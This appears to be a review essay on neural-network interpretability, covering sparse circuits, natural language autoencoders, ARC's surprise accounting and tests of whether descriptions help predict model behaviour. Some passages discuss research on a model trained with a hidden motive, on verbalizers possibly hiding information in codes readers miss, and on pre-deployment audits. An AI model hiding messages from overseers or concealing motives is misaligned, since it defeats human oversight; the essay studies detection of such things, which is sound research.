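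The researchers measured readability by the size of the circuit for a task. They wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two completions, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well with every other node held at its average activation. A node is a single neuron or channel through which a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, and the circuit's size is its number of edges.

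Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code about equally well. Deleting the few nodes in a circuit made the model much worse at the task, which confirms that the model relies on them.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. A person can work through all of this from memory.

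The circuit for nested lists supports better predictions. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. They could also cause errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too, so the description of the sparse model was also informative about networks the researchers had not analyzed.

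The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. They only partly understood the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. They call circuit size a proxy for interpretability, and one of their tests shows its limits, since the models with the fewest edges did not have the simplest nodes. The test replaced each node's range of activations with just two values, on and off, because an on-off node is easier to describe. This tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, although the results were noisy.

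*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from circuits to individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But a weight can contribute differently to different circuits, so explaining what it does in one circuit may not be enough.

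### What the short circuits cost

In a network of a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both.

The larger network takes more bits to describe, however, because the description has to include the positions of the nonzero weights. If there are 10 million nonzero weights among a billion positions, specifying where they are takes about 8.1 bits per weight. With 10 billion positions it takes about 11.4 bits per weight, which adds 33 million bits to the description of the whole network. But the circuits inside the larger network are smaller, so what it does on each task can be described more briefly.

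Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. A circuit's size includes only the edges that matter for one task, but the computer has to process the rest of the network too. Current AI chips get their speed from multiplying large blocks of neighbouring numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered, most of each block is zeros. The chip's more flexible units could skip the zeros, but they are about 16 times slower.

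According to one hypothesis, dense networks fit the calculations of a much larger sparse network into fewer neurons by using each neuron for several calculations. This probably explains some of their efficiency, but it also makes them hard to read. Separating the calculations makes each one easier to follow but requires a bigger network.

Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to become as capable as the leading dense ones. They suggest using sparse models to study particular behaviours of a dense model, and have trained sparse models alongside dense ones with translators between their activations. When they changed a "type of quotation mark" node in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker when they tried this on a different task. They also raise the possibility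 that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### Circuits made of neurons

Advocates of transcoders and sparse training believe that the neurons of ordinary language models are hard to interpret because each mixes unrelated concepts. A comparison by Ameisen and colleagues supports this. They compared transcoder features with neurons, ignoring the neurons' weaker activity, and the features did substantially better on every measure, including automatic interpretability scores.

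In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with a different kind of dictionary and studied sparsity rather than whether people can interpret each part.

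Neurons also have an advantage in description length. Anyone who has the network already has its neurons, so the sender does not need to send a separate dictionary. A graph of neurons also needs no error nodes for the neuron layers, because the neurons produce those layers' outputs exactly. But a reader still has to find out what each neuron does and how hundreds of them combine.

### Descriptions in plain English

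Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid labelling parts altogether. Their method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives the list of activations for one token at one layer and writes a text about it. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the text and tries to produce the original list. Training rewards the pair for reducing the average of

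|h − r|²

where h is the original list and r is the reconstruction. This is the squared distance between the two lists.

A text can be up to about 500 tokens long, or about 8,000 bits at 16 bits per token. That is several times the 1,405 bits that the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 needed for one token. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 93% for that autoencoder. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the texts are clearly not an especially compact code. Their advantage is that people can read them without first working out what each feature means.

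An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The plain-text descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model began to write in it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

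Researchers can also use the texts to change the model's behavior. In a poem about a carrot, the text for the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme for the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the text. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some results were odd.

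### Invented details and missed information

The texts contain false claims about what the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of these errors substantial, and further training did not reduce it. The errors are usually related to the truth. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

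Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises reading the texts for their themes and confirming any finding by other methods. A reader can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt, but has no comparable text for checking a claim that, for example, the model suspects it is being tested. Fluent prose may also make readers overconfident, as the participants in the disease-risk study were when they drew conclusions that a chart did not support.

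The text could also carry information that the reconstructor uses but people miss, because the formula doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer to write ordinary summaries and then penalising large departures from that style.

Researchers tested for hidden information by rewriting the verbalizer's texts and measuring how much worse the reconstructions became. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made little difference. If the verbalizer had been using word order or odd phrasing as a secret code, these changes should have destroyed the code. This is good evidence that most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

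Two other changes did considerable damage. One cut the text to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, because both changes remove content. That fully explains the effect of shortening the text. The effect of removing contradictions is more worrying, because the reconstructor apparently gets information from contradictory claims that a person may dismiss as noise. The researchers also think that enough further training would probably produce hidden codes, though they have not seen this happen.

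Even an accurate plain-text description leaves out the mechanism. A reader can learn from it that "rabbit" is present in the activations at the end of a line, but not which earlier features put it there or how the model will use it. The verbalizer is itself a language model that nobody fully understands, and its text may include inferences about things that the activations do not contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the texts on a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. AI auditors that could read the texts but not the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Because the auditors were AI systems, the result shows that the texts contain useful information but not how well people can use it.

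### When more length stops helping

A description of a language model could be as long as an encyclopedia and still be usable if readers could find the entries they need. Each entry would have to point to the others that matter. Ameisen and colleagues tried to provide such pointers by calculating the connections between features across all prompts. For a feature that makes the model more likely to name a game, many of the strongest connections were to features with no apparent relation to games. Because millions of features share the same activations, most are connected to some extent, including pairs that are never active together and so never affect each other.

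Giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together produced a more sensible list. But this weighting can miss cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive, since the two are rarely active at the same time. The connections were clearest when the researchers looked only at features active in two-digit addition, of which the smaller model has 2,931. This kind of index may therefore work for a narrow subject before it works for a whole model.

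A larger dictionary can even make a feature harder to find. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had split the idea into features for different contexts. Larger dictionaries reproduce the model more accurately, but they tended to split the idea further, so a reader who wants to know when the model writes "during" has to collect more features.

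A longer description helps when it adds something readers can use on its own, such as the Texas step between Dallas and Austin. It stops helping when readers have to combine more parts than they can keep in mind or can't tell which parts belong together. Readers can easily follow the nine-edge circuit for quotation marks, but they can't follow a pruned graph with hundreds of nodes until someone groups the nodes by hand. Plain English descriptions are easy to read, but describing a single layer for a 10,000-token transcript could take up to 5 million tokens. Reading 5 million tokens would take more than 200 hours at 25 characters a second and four characters per token.

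The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku is even longer. Eight-word labels for its 30 million features would fill about 2,400 novels of 100,000 words each, without describing how the features interact. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" can faithfully describe the model's mechanisms.

Someone investigating why a model answers in Russian can stop reading the graph once they find the cause. Reading a few parts, however clear, is not enough to establish that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their graphs would very likely miss some of the computation that matters for safety.

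They regard the method as a step toward better ones and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to divide up a model. Anthropic has since used the plain English texts in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so auditors can apply it only to sections of a long transcript, and Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

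## Scoring a description by the predictions it supports

Feature labels, circuit diagrams and plain English texts differ so much in form that their lengths are hard to compare. Another way to compare them is to measure how much each one improves someone's predictions of what the network will do. The result depends on who is predicting and how much time they have. With the list of weights for the modulo-113 network, a person doing one multiplication a second could predict any one of its answers in about 63 hours, while a computer could do it in a fraction of a second.

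Researchers have given this job to mathematical procedures, to language models and to people.

### Counting what remains surprising

In place of proofs, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) works with *heuristic explanations*. A heuristic explanation makes a best guess by treating anything it does not mention as random. For example, someone asked how many of the digits of pi are 0 would guess one in ten, although nobody has proved it, and would revise the guess if a pattern turned up. ARC scores these explanations by a method called *surprise accounting*:

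total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences described in the explanation. The second measures how surprising the network's behaviour still is to someone who knows about them. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so both terms are in bits. The length of a compact proof and the accuracy it guarantees, by contrast, have no common unit.

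ARC's example is a circuit with eight on-off inputs, which feed both a top half and a bottom half. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Each gate is either an AND, which is on if both its inputs are on, or an OR, which is on if at least one is. Some wires have a NOT, which reverses the signal. The circuit looks random, but its output is on for all 256 settings of the inputs.

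Without an explanation, each output was equally likely to be on or off, so the surprise was one bit per setting, or 256 bits in total.

Someone might first notice that the final gate is an OR. This takes 1 bit to state, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR is on for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

Next, they might compare each wire in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT, so the two always carry opposite signals. In later layers, both wires have a NOT or neither does. If the gates are otherwise random, the tendency towards opposite signals halves at each layer, and what remains at the final gate raises the probability of "on" from 0.75 to 0.78125. There are 15 pairs of wires, so this observation takes 15 bits, and it reduces the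 remaining surprise by 15.08 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven pairs take 7 bits. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B", so swapping the gates and reversing the inputs makes the bottom half the opposite of the top half. One of the two halves is always on, so the final OR is always on too.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
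|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The probability that a random circuit of this kind would have all these features is one in 2^23, or about one in 8.4 million. ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random and deriving the bottom half from it, so there is probably no better explanation.

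The pattern of NOTs lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, yet the final explanation depends on it. An automatic search that kept only observations with a clear immediate benefit would have discarded the pattern.

Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, but it takes the circuit as given and scores explanations of why the circuit behaves as it does. The shortest description of the 256 outputs is "always on", which leaves out the circuit. If a network has only memorised facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

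### Which circuits count as possible

An objection to this method is that the numbers depend on what else the circuit might have been. Noticing the OR takes 1 bit only under the assumption that every gate is an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely, noticing the OR would take 4 bits, the seven matching pairs would take 28 bits instead of 7, and the full explanation would take 47 bits instead of 23.

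The example's author replied that the choice was indeed somewhat arbitrary and that this stands in the way of a formal theory. Rather than settle on one official set of possible circuits, the author hoped to allow explanations that combine several sets, including subjective ones, but the problem remained unresolved.

This is the same problem as the choice of decoder. The arbitrariness matters little here, because 47 bits is still far below the 110 bits that would remain if someone noticed only the OR, but it could reverse the ranking of two explanations with similar totals.

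### Explanations that only a computer can use

People can follow the explanation of this circuit, but the formula doesn't require that. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explicitly allows explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. They would be written in a formal language, and an algorithm, rather than a person, would read them to estimate, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic.

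The usual way to estimate an event's probability is to run the network on random inputs and count how often the event occurs, which fails when the event is very rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of one in 10^18, so seeing it happen would take roughly 10^18 runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs altogether.

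ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The algorithm must work from the network's structure. If it tries 100 inputs and the output is on every time, it may count those 100 cases, but it may not assume that untried inputs behave similarly unless the explanation gives a reason.

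ARC noticed that an explanation could satisfy its first version of the principle by stating only the correct estimate. The revised version therefore adds a second input, the context, and requires good estimates on average over random contexts. A context of 50 bits has about 10^15 possible values, so a list of the right estimate for each would take up far more space than the weights of any current network.

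Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, report the main success so far. They estimated the average output of simple networks with random weights without running the networks on any inputs. Their method uses the weights to calculate the averages of the first layer's activations and how those activations vary together. It then uses these results to calculate the same quantities for the next layer, and so on to the output. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

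Random networks have learned nothing, however, so the method did not need to explain what they had learned. Trained networks are harder, and in a 2026 overview of the agenda, a researcher at ARC admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving them. The researcher's best guess is that explanations should be compressed descriptions. For AlphaZero, the explanation might be a series of programs for a computer to use, starting with a very short one that recreates the network by training it and continuing with longer ones that do so in less time. The series would account for both description length and running time.

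In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC succeeded, it would have complete descriptions that support accurate predictions but that nobody understands.

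### Predicting a neuron's activity from its label

Most interpretability researchers still want descriptions that people can read, and many use a language model as a cheap substitute for a human reader. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to score neuron labels. One language model is given texts on which a neuron is active and writes a label for it. A second model is given only the label and some new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers now use this method for features too.

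The score depends heavily on the choice of texts. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "bank" when it means a riverbank, but its label is just "the word bank". The test text has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are "bank" with that meaning.

| Financial banks in the test text | Score of the label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 0.30 |

The label is equally wrong in all three cases. If the texts come mostly from passages where the feature is strongly active, they may include no counterexamples. A label that is too broad, like the first one that Ameisen and colleagues gave their "6 plus 9" feature, would then score well.

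Neither this test nor the odd-one-out task that Bushnaq and colleagues used measures what a feature does. A label can perfectly predict when a feature is active even if deleting the feature would not change the network's output.

### When the predictor ignores the description

A language model may also predict well without using the description. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied networks that sort texts into categories, for example, biographies by profession. They gave language models different explanations of how a network sorts texts and asked them to predict its choices on new texts. The network had misclassified half of the test texts, so a language model that always chose the true category would score 50%.

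On several collections of texts, the models scored over 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. To do so, they had to match at least 40% of the network's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations made little difference. In one comparison, one explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another contrasted "dentist" with words such as "professor" and "faculty". The average score was 71% with either. Explanations helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

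One existing remedy is to replace the category names with codes such as "Class 0", so that the model must learn each code's meaning from the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested this with a fake explanation that only named the category behind each code. It scored higher than every real method, although it contained nothing about how the network decides. They recommend including such a fake in every test of this kind and using more of the network's mistakes. The four models they used as predictors were fairly small, and one did not benefit from explanations at all, so the results may differ for stronger models.

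In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a harder task for stronger predictors. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested what caused it by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. The program had a function with parameters named `max` and `min`, and Gemma apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. After the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

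The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations. One tool listed the active features of a sparse autoencoder with their labels, and another, the natural language autoencoder, described activations in plain English. The predictor could read up to 2,400 feature labels per question, based on a maximum of five requests, 32 tokens per request and 15 features per token.

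None of the tools improved the predictor's predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another AI system had spent a night trying to improve the instructions. The tools changed some of the predictor's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the plain English texts explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

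The descriptions can still be useful, since the same kinds of tool have helped AI auditors find motives that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A planted motive may leave a clear trace that a list of concepts can reveal, while predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing how the concepts are connected. Researchers usually establish those connections by changing activations, which Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor do. A circuit diagram includes connections, so it might do better on this test, but they did not try one.

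### Asking people about changed questions

If a description is meant to inform people, the most direct test is whether it helps them predict what the network will do. Chen and colleagues proposed such a test in 2023, called *counterfactual simulatability*. A person sees a question, a model's answer and an explanation of that answer, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question.

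Answers to some changed questions are easy to predict without an explanation, so later studies compare predictions made with and without one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) formally defines this comparison in two phases. The predictor is given the original question, the answer and the changed question in the first phase, and the explanation as well in the second.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

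(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions about a model's answers from 70% to 77%, it adds 7 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 23%. Researchers asked 18 language models to judge cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. They then changed one or two details of each case. The models' explanations improved predictions of their answers to the changed cases by 11% to 37% of the possible amount. These explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks.

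Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

All the predictors in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people as well. They predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without seeing its explanation of a related answer and then after seeing it.

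| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain is only 14 more correct predictions out of 700, about 5% of the possible improvement, and may be due to chance. Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. On the same kind of task, weak language models gained about 30 percentage points and strong ones about 15. These gains are not directly comparable with the participants', because the models could decide that an answer was impossible to infer, while the people always had to guess. The models were also poor substitutes for individual people, making the same yes-or-no prediction as the participants only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

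The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Some participants instead relied on details that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. One read that delivering mail is less dangerous than some other jobs, and concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous.

The choice of questions also affects the score. Hong and Roth changed the questions in seven ways, and the effect of explanations on people's accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. Some questions are also poor tests of an explanation because they depend on information it does not include. In an example from Chen and colleagues that Mayne and colleagues discuss, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The changed question asks whether a pea weighs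 as much as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, someone would need to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

These studies all used models' explanations of their own answers, not descriptions of a network's mechanism. They show how to run a trial with readers, but not how one would turn out for a circuit diagram.

### Perfect scores without understanding

A lookup table predicts perfectly on every case it lists, and it can be very short if there are few cases. Suppose a medical case has nine details, each with three possible values, and the test changes one or two of them. There are 18 ways to change one detail and 144 ways to change two, so a list of the model's yes-or-no answers takes 162 bits, or about 20 characters. No explanation in English could be as accurate in so little space, yet a reader would learn nothing from the list about why the model answers as it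 does.

The revised matching sampling principle suggests, as a remedy, fixing the description first and then drawing questions at random from a set too large to list. With the same nine details but no limit on the number of changes, there are 19,683 possible cases. Listing the answers would take about 2,460 characters, while a paragraph stating the model's criteria would stay the same length.

Questions about inputs, however many there are, test only the input-output rule, so `(a+b)%113` would get a nearly perfect score for the modulo-113 network. To test whether someone understands the mechanism, the questions must include changes inside the network, such as removing a frequency or replacing the Texas features with California features.

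The predictor's ability can also make the score misleading. A computer can use the list of weights to predict the effect of any change, inside or outside the network, so the list would get the highest possible score. A strong language model might combine thousands of feature labels that no person could keep in mind. A good description would score zero if the predictor can already predict correctly without it. A prediction score therefore means little unless researchers also report who or what the predictor was, what information it started with and how long it had.

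### Kepler and the stenographer

Prediction is also central to a philosophical dispute about whether understanding is anything more than compression. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended a version of this view in 2018, arguing that a person understands something to the extent that they have a compact representation of it and can get useful information from that representation.

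Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, object that compressing data does not always make its subject easier to understand. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws that made the planets easier to understand. A stenographer could also have compressed the records by copying them in shorthand, but that would not have helped anyone understand the planets.

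The stenographer's version could be the shorter one. Suppose the record has 10,000 entries of 240 bits each, with 40 bits for the planet's position and 200 for names, dates and set phrases. Shorthand reduces those 200 bits to 20, so the record shrinks from 2.4 million bits to 600,000. Kepler's laws let a reader calculate each position approximately, so each entry needs only a correction of, say, 15 bits instead of the full 40. If the wording stays in full, the record still takes about 2.15 million bits. The shorthand saves about seven times as many bits, but only the laws help a reader predict where Venus will be next month.

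This objection is strong against Chaitin's slogan but weaker against Wilkenfeld, who requires the representation to yield useful information. If useful information includes positions that nobody has recorded yet, Kepler's version is also better by Wilkenfeld's standard. But the definition then depends largely on prediction and less on the number of bits saved.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore put prediction first. On their account, someone understands a thing when they have a mental model of how its parts are related that lets them predict what will happen. A good model also makes a shorter description possible, because people need not separately store what they can predict. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding.

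They accept that even a zip program detects structure of a sort, but this structure is in the text, not in what the text is about. They ask which structure made a compressed description shorter, and the same question applies to a description of a network. The numbers in a list of weights might repeat because of the file format, the training procedure or the mechanism, and the number of bits saved would not show which.

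### Why human understanding is short

Scoring models only by their predictions would favour any accurate model, however complicated. Queloz and Beckmann give two kinds of reason why people prefer simple ones. The first is that people have limited memory and must be able to work with a model in their heads. The second is that they have to teach what they know and show others that they understand it, as a doctor does when explaining a diagnosis to a patient. A few clear principles are easier to show and teach than thousands of small adjustments.

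Neural networks are under no such pressure, so Queloz and Beckmann expect training for accuracy alone to produce what they call *opaque understanding*, which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. This would explain why networks can be so hard to describe even if their concepts are not alien. Their knowledge may never have been simplified the way human knowledge is when people teach it.

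The explanation is plausible, but Queloz and Beckmann argue for it from the purposes that the concept of understanding serves and do not test it. They also have to account for experts who cannot put their knowledge into words, such as chess grandmasters with a sense for good positions. They reply that these experts still compress what they have seen, and that the pressure to state principles is stronger in some fields than in others. Without an independent measure of that pressure, almost any degree of simplicity would fit the theory.

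They express the balance between accuracy and simplicity with a formula close to the two-part code:

L(D given M) + λ L(M)

Here D is what the person will observe in future, M is their mental model, and λ is the weight they give to simplicity. The formula is meant to explain why nobody reasons with "not both" as the only connective. Doing so would reduce L(M) by less than it would increase the other term.

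The formula works less well for descriptions that are short but slow to use. The recipe for training the modulo-113 network makes both terms small, although nobody could use it to make predictions in their head. Queloz and Beckmann say that a model must be easy to manipulate in thought, but they include this in L(M), which counts bits, not steps. The formula would need a separate term for the number of steps needed to use a description.

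Their account also matters for who should make the predictions in a test. They treat correct answers to "what if" questions as a sign of understanding, not as understanding itself. They think the sign is fairly reliable because people, at least, struggle to answer such questions consistently without a good mental model. A computer can answer them all without such a model, by running the weights. Correct predictions from a description are therefore evidence of some understanding if a person makes them. If a machine makes them, they show only that the description contains the necessary information, which a human reader may be unable to extract.
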